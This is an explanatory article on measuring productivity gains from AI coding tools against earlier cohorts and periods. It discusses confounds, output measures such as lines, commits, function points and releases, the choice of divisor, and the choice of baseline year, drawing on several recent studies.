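# Measuring productivity gains from AI tools against earlier cohorts and periods

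## What it means to compare AI-assisted output with the past

One common way to estimate how AI tools affect productivity is to compare people who use them with people who did similar work before the tools existed. An analyst divides the present group's output by the labour that went into it, then divides the result by the same figure for an earlier year or intake. If programmers now finish twice as much per month as programmers did in 2020, the analyst reports a doubling. Teachers have compared successive classes of students, software firms have compared successive years of their own records, and AI laboratories, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have made such comparisons among their own engineers. Most of the evidence comes from software, because programmers keep their code in repositories, archives that log who changed what and when, and many of these logs began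 well before the first AI tools.

Interpreting a change in output since 2020 takes longer than calculating it, because the people and their work have also changed.

### The terms

An output rate is output divided by the labour that produced it. Examples are function points per student and merged lines of code per engineer per day. A function point is a unit of software size based on what a program does for its user, regardless of its line count. A merged line is a line of code that the team has accepted into its shared code. A cohort is a group that enters the same course, job or programme at the same time, such as the students who start a software engineering course in autumn 2021.

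The historical baseline is the output rate of an earlier cohort or period, used to estimate what would have happened without the AI tools. A baseline may cover several years and many people with quite different rates, so the analyst has to choose a single figure to represent it, called the standard output rate. The output ratio, R, is the present output rate divided by the standard output rate. An R of 1 means no change, and an R of 2.4 means that people now produce 140 per cent more per unit of labour than the standard.

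R measures the difference between two groups, whatever its cause. The AI effect is the part of that difference caused by the tools. A confound is any difference between the groups, other than the tools, that changes measured output.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of AI tools requires knowing what the same people would have produced at the same time without them. Social scientists call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard textbook on research design, defines an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened without the treatment. It gives the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic disease that damages the brain unless a baby goes on a special diet in the first weeks of life. The same baby cannot both have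 the diet and not have it. A researcher could look instead at similar babies who never had the diet, but those are different babies. Or the researcher could look at the same babies before the diet began, but time has passed since then and other things have happened to them.

A comparison between this year's AI-assisted programmers and the programmers of five years ago usually has two defects, because both the people and the time are different. A firm that follows the same engineers before and after they get the tools removes the difference in people but not the difference in time.

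Shadish and colleagues also repeat the philosopher John Stuart Mill's test for causation, which requires that the cause came before the effect, that the two are related, and that no other plausible explanation remains. Comparisons with the past tend to pass the first two parts easily, because output was higher after the tools arrived, but they have trouble with the third. The blog post *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* describes a company that starts using AI in January and ships pull requests (proposed code changes that await review) faster by June. In the same months, the company hires twelve engineers, rebuilds its system for testing and releasing code, and switches cloud provider, any of which could explain the increase in speed.

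### Splitting the ratio

Write N for the present output rate with the tools, S for the standard output rate, and C for the counterfactual: the rate that the present people would reach on their present work without the tools. Then

R = N / S = (N / C) × (C / S).

As long as all three rates count output in the same way, this is plain algebra and always holds. N / C is the AI effect. C / S is everything else, the amount by which output would have moved anyway. It helps to divide "everything else" further, by the kind of thing that changed:

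R = AI effect × cohort factor × task factor × team-size factor × measurement factor × period factor

Each factor is a ratio of present to past. A factor of 1 means nothing relevant changed, and a factor above 1 raises R.

| Factor | What it covers | A change that would raise R |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect | The tools | Engineers finish the same work in fewer days |
| Cohort factor | Who does the work | The new intake has more programming experience |
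| Task factor | What kinds of work they do, and how hard these are | More new features, fewer obscure bugs |
| Team-size factor | How many people share the work | Smaller teams spend less time coordinating |
| Measurement factor | How the count records the same piece of work | Programs with the same function now run to more lines |
| Period factor | Other circumstances that changed with time | A faster testing system, a closer deadline |

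The last example in the measurement row is hard to classify. If an AI tool writes forty lines where a person would have written twenty, the tool caused the extra lines, but nobody benefits from them. This verbosity belongs under measurement so that the AI effect includes only useful work.

Suppose a team produced 10 units per person-month (one person's work for one month) before it had AI tools and now produces 24 with them, so R = 2.4. Suppose also that the new people are 1.2 times as productive as their predecessors would have been on the same work, and that their tasks are easy enough that the same person would complete 1.25 times as many in the same time. If nothing else changed, the present team would have produced 10 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 15 units per person-month without the tools. The AI effect is therefore 24 / 15 = 1.6, a 60 per cent increase in output. The total increase of 140 per cent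 also includes the gains from more productive staff and easier tasks.

Confounds can also make the AI effect look smaller than it is. If the new people were beginners, 0.8 times as productive as their predecessors, and the tasks were unchanged, the same R of 2.4 would imply an AI effect of 3.

Small confounds can have a large combined effect because they multiply. Five factors of 1.1, each a change of 10 per cent that few managers would notice, come to about 1.61. A firm whose AI tools had no effect could therefore show a ratio of 1.6. The uncertainty multiplies as well. In the invented example, an analyst who knew only that the cohort factor lay between 1 and 1.4 and the task factor between 1 and 1.5 could narrow the AI effect only to between 1.14 and 2.4.

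### Why the split is bookkeeping

The six-part formula is a simplification because its factors can interact, meaning that the size of one factor's effect can depend on the level of another. Shadish and colleagues give the example of aspirin, which relieves tension headaches a great deal but migraines very little, so its effect can't be stated as a single number without specifying the type of headache. Likewise, a coding tool may double the speed of routine work but not help with a subtle bug, in which case changing the tasks changes the AI effect itself.

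For the invented team, suppose that without tools the old staff produced 10 units a month on the old tasks and would have produced 11 on the new ones, while the new staff would produce 12 on the old tasks and 15 on the new. An analyst who changes the people first finds a cohort factor of 1.2 and a task factor of 1.25. One who changes the tasks first finds a task factor of 1.1 and a cohort factor of about 1.36. Both splits are valid, and either way the new staff's output on the new tasks without tools is 15 units and the AI effect is 1.6.

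The AI effect can also vary with the staff and their tasks. Suppose the tools would have raised the old staff's output on the old tasks from 10 to 20, an effect of 2, compared with 1.6 for the present staff on present tasks. C therefore has to refer to the present people and the present work. Any estimate of the AI effect has to specify the group and tasks it covers, and an estimate from one firm won't carry over unchanged to another with different staff. Within those limits, the formula is useful as a checklist of factors. An analyst who leaves a factor out has in effect set it to 1, and readers can ask whether 1 is believable.

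### Why people use the method anyway

People compare with the past mostly because the data already exist. Walser (2014), in *Quasi-Experiments in Schools*, argues for using earlier cohorts as controls in education on practical grounds that apply just as well to a software firm. Because the earlier group's results are already on record, the evaluation costs little and barely disrupts anyone's routine. Nobody has to go without the programme to form a control group. An evaluator can also do all of this afterwards, even if no one thought of measuring anything when the programme began.

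The second of these reasons has grown stronger as AI tools have become popular, because a comparison within the same period needs people who lack the tools, and they are getting hard to find. From August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks, and then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the reluctance, but it attributed most of it to developers expecting more from the tools. It concluded that the experiment gave an unreliable signal of the current effect. Records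 of work from 2019 avoid this problem because that work has already been done without AI.

In a concurrent study, members of the control group may start using the treatment themselves. Methodologists call this diffusion, and it is easy to imagine when the treatment is a chatbot in a browser tab. Walser points out that diffusion cannot affect a control group from before the programme. Members of the earlier group also cannot work harder out of rivalry, or lose motivation because they were passed over, since they did not know there would be a comparison.

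The drawback is that the analyst can use only the data that was stored at the time. Code repositories record commits, which are individual saved changes to the code, but not hours worked. If nobody logged hours in 2019, the analyst can't recover them now.

### Cohort designs in social science

The method is much older than AI tools. In 1963 the psychologists Campbell and Stanley described the recurrent institutional cycle design, for places such as schools and apprenticeships where one group after another goes through the same process. It came out of a study comparing Air Force cadets' attitudes before and after a year of training. The researchers could not send half of an entering class back to civilian life as controls, so they compared cadets who had been through the training with cadets who had just arrived, measuring both at the same time. They also measured one class in its first week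 and again about 13 months later. A difference between classes might merely reflect a change in recruitment from one year to the next, and a difference over time might reflect outside events. If both comparisons pointed the same way, neither explanation would account for both results.

Cook and Campbell developed the idea of using cohorts as control groups in a 1979 book, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell developed it further in 2002. *Merging the accountability and scientific research requirements* (Stockard, 2011) traces this history and quotes the four conditions under which the 2002 book recommends the method. One cohort must get the treatment while neighbouring cohorts do not. The cohorts must differ only in minor ways. The organisation must insist on giving the treatment to everybody, so that only past controls are possible. Its archives must also be good enough to build the comparison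 from. A software firm that gives every engineer an AI assistant easily meets three of these conditions, so the comparison depends on whether its cohorts differ only in minor ways.

In schools that condition is often reasonable, since this year's eight-year-olds in a town resemble last year's. Stockard applied the design to a reading curriculum at eighteen sites and got results close to those of earlier reviews that pooled many studies. That is encouraging, but the test scores came from reports that the curriculum's publisher had circulated, and Stockard worked for an institute devoted to the teaching method behind it. Even in schools, matching the children does not account for outside events. Walser, following the 2002 book, notes that only a second group, measured at the same times but without the treatment, can do that. Most comparisons of AI-assisted work with the past have no such group,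 and they often reach back several years, while a school can use the previous year's class.

### When the tools arrived

How far back a baseline has to reach depends on when programmers got which tools. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of its Copilot assistant, with a limited number of places, on 29 June 2021. Copilot suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2022) reported that Copilot went on general sale on 21 June 2022. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

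Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own instead of only suggesting text, came in early 2025. Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed in April. Real use came later than these releases, however. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recalls that Claude Code needed correcting too often to be a clear help until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and he describes another jump in June and July 2026. This is one person's experience, though METR also saw agent use spread among open-source developers during 2025.

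A baseline from 2020 predates these AI tools, one from late 2022 includes some Copilot users, and one from 2024 includes many chatbot users. With a 2024 baseline, R compares newer AI tools with older ones. Suppose half the people in the baseline year had an assistant that raised their output by 20 per cent. The standard output rate would then be 10 per cent higher than the rate without tools, and a ratio that should have been 2.4 would come out at about 2.2. Using a 2020 baseline avoids this, but allows more years for the staff, the tasks and everything else to change.

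## What is counted as output, and per what

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated that AI coding tools multiply the lines of code a developer changes by 17.3 and the software releases they publish by 1.3. A firm could truthfully report either figure as its gain from AI. So before looking for confounds, an analyst has to decide what to count as output and what to divide it by.

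### Lines of code

Lines of code are the easiest output to count, because a repository's log shows how many lines each change added and deleted. An analyst can count the lines present on a given date or the lines added over a period. Shakil, Brabrand and Denny (2026), in *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era*, counted the lines present in 260 student projects from 2021 to 2025, excluding comments, blank lines and downloaded packages. In each project, a team of five or six built software for an outside client over 13 weeks. The median project had about 3,400 lines in 2021–2023 and about 10,000 in 2024–2025. The researchers did not observe who used AI, and they warn that course staff, marking criteria and the ready-made code in project templates also changed.

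Measured output can depend heavily on what the count leaves out. Developers in Demirer and colleagues' study who took up Copilot in 2022 averaged about 42,000 changed lines a week before they had the tool, while the median was about 2,200. Nobody types that much, so a few people who copy in whole libraries or data files probably account for most of the average.

Measured output also depends on when the code is counted. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, only 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' commits. The agent rewrote the rest or the user discarded it. A firm that counts lines from its AI tool's logs will therefore get a much higher figure than one that counts merged lines.

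### Verbosity

Measuring how far verbosity raises the count requires similar tasks done with and without AI. METR's trial in early 2025 provided some by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reported on the ten developers in that trial who had tasks of both kinds. Kwa estimated that they added 1.83 times as many lines per finished pull request when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), but called the estimate "sketchy".

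Suppose a firm's merged lines per engineer have quadrupled. Dividing by 1.22 gives 3.3, and dividing by 2.57 gives 1.6. With data from only ten developers, the firm can't tell whether its engineers produce 60 per cent more or 230 per cent more. The correction also assumes that the extra lines did nothing useful, though some may have been features or checks that the developers would have skipped without help.

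The tools in that trial dated from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so they were well over a year old by late 2026. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) provides a newer estimate, comparing 6,728 patches (sets of code changes) by AI agents with human developers' patches for the same problems. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09, so most of the extra lines were tests. By the study's measure, 11 per cent of the agents' non-test code was unneeded, against about 14 per cent of the developers'.

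On these figures, how verbose recent tools look depends mostly on whether the line count includes tests. Tests have some value, but a team that used to write few will see its line count jump when an agent writes them unasked. The agents in this study also worked alone on fixed problems, whereas a developer at work may trim the agent's code or ask for more.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) gives a less favourable picture, reporting that AI-written patches are getting larger. Two AI models judged the patches that were longer than the human version, and attributed the extra length to wordy code in about 60 per cent of cases and to changes beyond the task in 50 to 65 per cent. The percentages cover only these longer patches, so they don't measure how common bloat is.

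### Commits and pull requests

A commit can hold two lines or two thousand, so verbosity does not directly affect the number of commits, but programmers' habits affect it. A programmer who commits after every small step will have ten commits where a colleague has one, as will an agent told to save its progress often. Some teams also squash a whole piece of work into a single commit before merging, so changing that policy would immediately change the count.

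AI does not seem to be splitting work into smaller commits. In the student projects, the median number of commits per team rose from about 100 to about 300, while the lines changed per commit showed no clear trend. Demirer and colleagues also found that lines per commit did not fall after developers adopted AI tools. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that very large commits were almost twice as common among AI-assisted commits as among human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared a small sample of 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects, and found that the median commit added 52 lines for the agent and 28 for the humans. A commit count understates the gain if larger commits contain more useful work, but not if they are only wordier.

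A pull request is closer to a finished job, because colleagues review the change and decide whether to accept it. Its size still depends on who or what opened it, so it is not a fixed amount of work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from Claude and from another agent, Devin, changed more lines than human ones, while Copilot's changed fewer. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that human pull requests touched more files and contained more commits than those from agents. These results need not conflict, since the agents and projects differed.

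Agents can also open pull requests that nobody accepts. Suppose a team used to open 100 a month and merge 80, and with agents it opens 200 and merges 100. Opened requests have doubled, merged requests have risen by a quarter, and the reviewers have 100 more to read.

### Function points

Function points avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on the code. In COSMIC, a standard way of counting them, the counter lists the events that the software must respond to and then the movements of data in each response. Each movement scores one point. An Entry brings a group of data in from the user, an Exit sends one out to the user, a Read fetches one from storage and a Write stores one.

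COSMIC's *Measurement Strategy Examples* include a personnel system. When a new person joins the firm, someone in the personnel department uses a function called "Create employee":

| Movement | Data that moves | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The employee's basic details | 1 |
| Entry | Starting salary and its date | 1 |
| Read | Existing records, to check that the ID is not already in use | 1 |
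| Write | The employee's basic details | 1 |
| Write | The first entry in the salary history | 1 |
| Exit | Confirmation or error messages | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

Error and confirmation messages together count as one Exit, and menus and blank forms are not counted. The method counts types of movement, not how often they happen, so the score is 6 whether the firm hires one person a year or a thousand. It is also 6 whether a programmer wrote the function in 60 lines or an AI tool wrote it in 150.

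COSMIC does not score calculations separately, so a payroll function with complex tax rules scores the same as one that multiplies hours by pay if the same data go in and out. It also gives points for useless functions. If an AI tool adds a second screen that lists employees, with one Entry, one Read and one Exit, the system gains 3 points even if nobody opens it. A counter working from the original requirements would leave that screen out, but one working backwards from the finished software would include it, and COSMIC allows both. The main practical drawback is that someone has to do the counting, and few firms did it in 2019.

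*Amplifiers or Equalizers?* (Kataoka, Li and Matsuno, 2025) used COSMIC points to compare two classes of third-year students in Japan, who each spent five weeks building an application of their choice. The course instructor, who had taught software engineering for over 20 years, counted the points. The 48 students of 2024 averaged 9.56 points. The 46 students of 2025, who had stronger AI models, averaged 30.13, about 3.2 times as many. Most of the 2024 class already used the free version of ChatGPT, so the ratio compares newer tools with older ones.

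The researchers also ran 24 tests on each project. Projects by students with better programming skills passed more of them, but skill had almost no relation to the number of function points. An application can therefore have many function points and still be unreliable.

### Releases and finished papers

A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers package for others to use. GitHub records releases, and an app store shows when each app first appeared. A release comes after writing, review and testing, so it is a better measure of finished work than a commit. But release counts are easy to inflate, because a team can publish every small fix as a new version, and one person with an AI tool can publish an app that nobody wants.

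Releases are also rare, which makes the estimates shaky. Demirer and colleagues could include only developers who had published at least one release in the weeks before they took up the tool. That left 2,800 of the roughly 17,300 Claude Code users in the study. Their releases rose by 29 per cent, while releases by users of OpenAI's Codex rose by almost nothing.

For researchers, the matching measure is finished papers, and an analyst might count either manuscripts posted online or articles accepted by journals. Either count reflects a whole project, from idea to write-up. But AI can raise either count without adding knowledge, by making it quicker to draft a thin result or split one study into three papers. Counting only accepted papers helps as long as reviewers keep their standards while submissions grow, but it adds a delay, because a paper that appears this year may describe work from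 two years ago.

Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers may still have gained from the extra choice, but by less than the threefold rise in releases.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to the user

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, supervised agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and return with a pull request. For each person who took up a tool, the researchers found a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier and compared how the output of the two changed. They went back a year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. These are the gains 21 to 30 weeks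 after adoption, in per cent:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 1.3 times |

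The last column adds up the gains from the separate tools. For commits, gains of 36, 109 and 34 per cent come to about 180 per cent, the study's headline figure for coding activity. No single group of developers showed that gain. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who started using agents in 2025.

The researchers explain the shrinkage by the human work that each stage needs. Someone has to check the code, review the pull request and decide that the program is ready, and more code does not give that person more time. In their model, if one stage's output rises by a factor G and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by

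G(next) = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output depends on the supply from the stage before, and σ is how easily that supply can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Lines rose by a factor of 3.28 with autocomplete. Applying the formula stage by stage gives factors of 1.54 for files (1.51 measured), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for repositories (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage by only 59 per cent, because G^ρ falls to zero and leaves 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59.

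The close fit is weak evidence for the model, since the researchers chose θ and σ to match those same five results. The results from supervised agents are more informative, because the gains in files, commits and pull requests were well above what the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines. This suggests that agents also help with the later stages. If so, the gap between code and releases may narrow as the tools improve.

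Verbosity could instead explain the shrinkage at the top of the table, since wordy code raises the line count and nothing else. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete shows the same shrinkage even though the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. This does not rule out verbosity, because a developer can accept a long suggestion as easily as a short one. But verbosity cannot explain the lower part of the table, where commits rise 2.8 times and releases 1.3 times.

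Counting releases does not show whether anyone uses the software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new releases collected in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google's or Chrome's. On Apple's, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try apps than before, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The data also leave out software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

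An engineering manager and a customer can therefore look at the same team and see very different gains. The measures in the lower rows of the table are closer to what customers care about, but they are noisier and slower to respond, so a firm with four releases a year will wait a long time for a clear result. Reporting two or three measures from different stages is safer than relying on one.

### Per what

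Even when output is counted the same way, the average gain depends on how the analyst combines people. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their personal gains of 100 and 10 per cent average 55 per cent, but their combined output rises from 101 to 112, or about 11 per cent. (The paper gives 5 per cent, because it divides the average increase by their combined output.) The study's estimates are averages of personal gains, and the least active quarter of developers gained the most from supervised agents, 217 per cent against 62 per cent for the most active quarter. A firm that divides its total output by its staff would therefore see a smaller rise than the study's averages suggest.

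Headcount is the simplest divisor. Payroll records go back many years and AI tools do not change them directly. But a firm that hires fifty salespeople lowers its output per employee even if nothing changes among its programmers, so the analyst has to decide which jobs to include and count the same ones in both periods.

Many analysts use active contributors instead, since repositories show who contributed. Anthropic, for example, counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, according to Kwa. This divisor changes whenever people start or stop contributing occasionally. In a hypothetical firm of 200 employees, 50 engineers each produce 100 units a year before AI tools, and 50 occasional contributors, such as designers and analysts, each produce 4. The tools double each engineer's output, but the occasional contributors still produce 4 units each.

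| Case | Output | Active contributors | Output per active contributor | Ratio per active contributor | Ratio per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 5,200 | 100 | 52 | | |
| Same 100 people contribute | 10,200 | 100 | 102 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| The other 100 employees start contributing | 10,600 | 200 | 53 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Occasional contributors stop | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 3.85 | 1.92 |

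The engineers doubled their output in all three cases, yet the ratio per active contributor runs from 1.02 to 3.85. AI tools could lower a firm's ratio by letting people who never wrote code make small changes, or raise it by letting engineers handle small requests that used to go to a designer. Kwa mentions both possibilities for Anthropic and thinks it unlikely that a shrinking pool of occasional contributors explains its figures. An analyst with access to the records can check for these effects by following a fixed group of people or by requiring more than one contribution to count someone as active.

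Output per contributor also depends on the window over which contributors are counted. Suppose a firm always has 60 engineers, each producing at a rate of 100 units a year, but 20 leave during the year and are replaced. Over twelve months the repository has 80 contributors and 6,000 units, or 75 each. If nobody leaves the following year, the same output divided by 60 contributors is 100 each, which is 1.33 times as high entirely because of lower turnover.

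Active days are the days on which a person or team made at least one commit. Dividing by them makes a large difference for the student projects. Between 2021 and 2025, the median team went from 63 commits to 300, a ratio of 4.8, while commits per active day went from 3.3 to 5.4, a ratio of 1.6. The ratios differ because later teams also committed on roughly three times as many days. If the extra days were extra effort, 1.6 is the better guide to the teams' productivity. But if some days count as active only because an agent made a small commit while the students were in lectures, the count of active days is too high and 1.6 is too low.

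Hours come closest to measuring labour. If a programmer used to finish 10 units in a 40-hour week and now finishes 15 in 50 hours, output is 1.5 times as high per person but only 1.2 times as high per hour. Few firms have reliable records of programmers' hours, though, and agents have made hours harder to define, since a person may start a task, go to a meeting and come back to the result. All four divisors also leave out the cost of the AI itself. *SWE-chat* put the median cost at $2.71 per 100 committed lines for sessions in which users left nearly all the coding to the agent.

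### How studies measure productivity

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and professional developers, and found little agreement about what to measure. They counted 187 different markers, their word for any measure of productivity or something related to it, including survey questions. The typical paper used five or six. Even papers that used the same marker measured it differently. To measure task time, some researchers used a clock, others asked developers to rate their speed on a scale, and others coded interview answers. The reviewers concluded that they could compare most results only by direction, better or worse, not by size.

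Results also varied with how researchers measured productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71 per cent were positive, compared with 55 per cent of those based on objective measures. Some survey questions can hardly produce a negative result, because a developer who disagrees that a tool improved their productivity may mean either that it did nothing or that it slowed them down. The reviewers treat these comparisons as exploratory, since several results often came from the same paper.

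The 45 papers discussed confounds less than measures. Of the 27 that set out to study productivity itself, only 15 discussed any confounding variable in connection with their results. The reviewers listed 44 such variables, but 21 appeared only in METR's early-2025 trial, and the median paper discussed one. The most common were developers' experience, in six papers, and experience with AI tools and task complexity, in four each. Some papers measured the accuracy of the AI's output as a result, while others treated it as a confound.

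## Choosing the standard output rate

The standard output rate is an estimate of what current workers would produce on their current work without the tools. Nobody can observe that output, so analysts take the rate from one of five sources, each of which requires a different assumption about it.

| Source of the standard output rate | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|
| The last cohort before the tools | That year was typical, and only the tools have changed since |
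| The average of several earlier cohorts | Output varied around a steady level and would have stayed there |
| An earlier trend carried forward | Output would have kept growing at the same pace |
| An industry norm | The team would have worked like the projects behind the norm |
| The time a skilled person would take | Somebody can measure or estimate how long the same work takes by hand |

### Five years of one course

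The study of student projects by Shakil and colleagues shows how much the choice matters, because it reports figures for each year separately. The projects come from a compulsory final-year computer science course that runs twice a year, and the working prototype counts most towards the mark. The researchers collected 302 repositories from the ten semesters of 2021 to 2025 and kept 260 after removing empty ones, duplicates, templates and test repositories. They measured the code in week 7, when teams show a first working version, and again in week 13. Teams had five or six members and 13 weeks in every year, so lines of code per project can serve as a rough output rate, although nobody recorded hours.

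| Year | Projects | Median final size (thousand lines) | 2025 median divided by this year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 65 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 57 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 2024 | 51 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 68 | 11 | 1.0 |

The 2025 teams wrote 4.8 times as much code as the 2021 teams and 3.0 times as much as the 2022 teams. Both base years came before ChatGPT, yet the 2022 median is 1.6 times the 2021 median, so output in this course could rise by 60 per cent in a year with little help from AI. A ratio of 1.5 after the tools arrived would have been smaller than that earlier change.

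It is also hard to say which cohort was the last to work without AI tools. GitHub made Copilot free for verified students in June 2022, so some teams in the second semester of that year may have had it. The 2023 teams all had access to ChatGPT, but some may not have used it. Shakil and colleagues cite surveys of British undergraduates in which 53 per cent used generative AI for assessed work in late 2023 and 88 per cent a year later. The median project in 2023 was slightly shorter than in 2022, so either few teams benefited much from ChatGPT that year or something else reduced their output.

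That leaves 2021 as the year with the least AI, but it is a poor base because it has only 19 projects and the students worked partly from home under COVID-19 restrictions. The median of such a small cohort is unreliable. Suppose two-thirds of teams finish with projects between a third of the usual size and three times the usual size. A median from 19 teams is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, compared with about 1.4 for a median from 65. On that assumption, chance alone would make the median of one cohort at least 1.6 times the other's about one time in five when comparing cohorts of 19 and 65 teams.

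The 2021 cohort looks odd mainly at the end of the project. By week 7 its median team had 1,500 lines, much the same as the 1,400 of 2022, and then it added far less. The ratio therefore depends on the base year and on what the researchers measured:

| Measure | 2025 against 2021 | 2025 against 2022 | 2025 against 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines at week 13 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Lines at week 7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
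| Commits | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Error-handling lines per thousand lines | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

An author could make the changes look large or small using only correct figures, by choosing the base year for each measure. With 2021 as the base for code size and 2022 for error handling, the increases are 4.8 and 3.5 times. Swapping the base years gives 3.0 and 1.3 times.

### Mean or median

An analyst can average a year's projects with the mean or the median, but one unusual project can shift the mean much more than the median. Shakil and colleagues used medians to summarise commit sizes because student repositories often contain bulk imports.

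In an invented example, a base cohort of 19 teams averages 2,500 lines and a present cohort of 68 teams averages 10,000, for a ratio of 4. If one base team pastes in a library of 50,000 lines that the counting rules fail to exclude, the base average rises to about 5,100 lines and the ratio falls to 1.9, while the base median hardly moves. If a team in the larger present cohort pastes in the same library instead, that cohort's average rises by only about 740 lines and the ratio by 7 per cent.

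Medians, by contrast, can miss real gains. If the tools helped only the strongest quarter of teams, total output would rise but the median would not change. A firm that cares about its total output needs the mean, with the same rule for imports in both periods.

### Averages and trends

Averaging several earlier cohorts reduces the effect of one unusual year. The plain average of the 2021 and 2022 medians is 3,000 lines, which gives a ratio of 3.7 for 2025, but it gives the 19 projects of 2021 as much weight as the 65 of 2022. Weighting each median by its number of projects raises the average to about 3,400 lines and lowers the ratio to about 3.3. Shakil and colleagues pooled all the projects from 2021 to 2023 and found a median of 3,400 lines, which gives a ratio of 3.2.

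If output was already growing before the tools arrived, an average of past years is too low a standard, and the ratio includes growth that would have happened anyway. The remedy is to extend the earlier trend, which is easy to calculate but nearly useless with few years of data. Median output rose by 1,400 lines, or 61 per cent, from 2021 to 2022. If it had kept rising by 1,400 lines a year, the 2025 median would have been 7,900 lines, and the actual median of 11,000 would give a ratio of only 1.4. If it had kept rising by 61 per cent a year, the 2025 median would have been 15,400 lines, and the actual figure would look like a loss of nearly 30 per cent. A straight line fitted to the 2021, 2022 and 2023 medians predicts 4,800 lines and gives a ratio of 2.3.

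None of these three forecasts is reliable, since they come from two or three points, one of them uncertain. The study's own slope, about 2,000 lines a year, is also unsuitable as a baseline because it was fitted to all five cohorts. It therefore includes the jump of 2024 and 2025, and measuring 2025 against it would hide most of the change.

A trend is more useful where the record is longer and steadier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI's part in the company's own work, shows that lines of code merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. The last year, the average and the trend therefore all give nearly the same standard. However, Anthropic describes the base period of its headline figure as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another.

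Firms can also base the standard rate on a team's own earlier work. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) covers one year and compares sprints (short, fixed work periods) before and after teams adopted an in-house chatbot and Copilot. The short period leaves less time for other things to change, but the teams may still have been learning the tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) uses earlier projects by the same squad as its baseline. Four engineers had needed 8.93 hours per point of feature complexity, and one developer with AI needed 2.2. That is a 75 per cent fall in hours, but the paper reports 51 per cent. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the paper gives both rates alongside the percentage. The paper also reports that the study could not fully control for differences in complexity between the old and new features.

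### Why the student study does not credit AI

Shakil and colleagues did not observe who used AI, so they describe their results only as changes that coincided with its spread. They divide the periods before and after AI by when students could get the tools. The later years also included no group of teams that went without AI.

They list changes between semesters in course staff, marking criteria, project templates and types of project, as well as remote work in 2021 and part of 2022. Working from home may have reduced those teams' output and so raised any ratio that uses it as the base.

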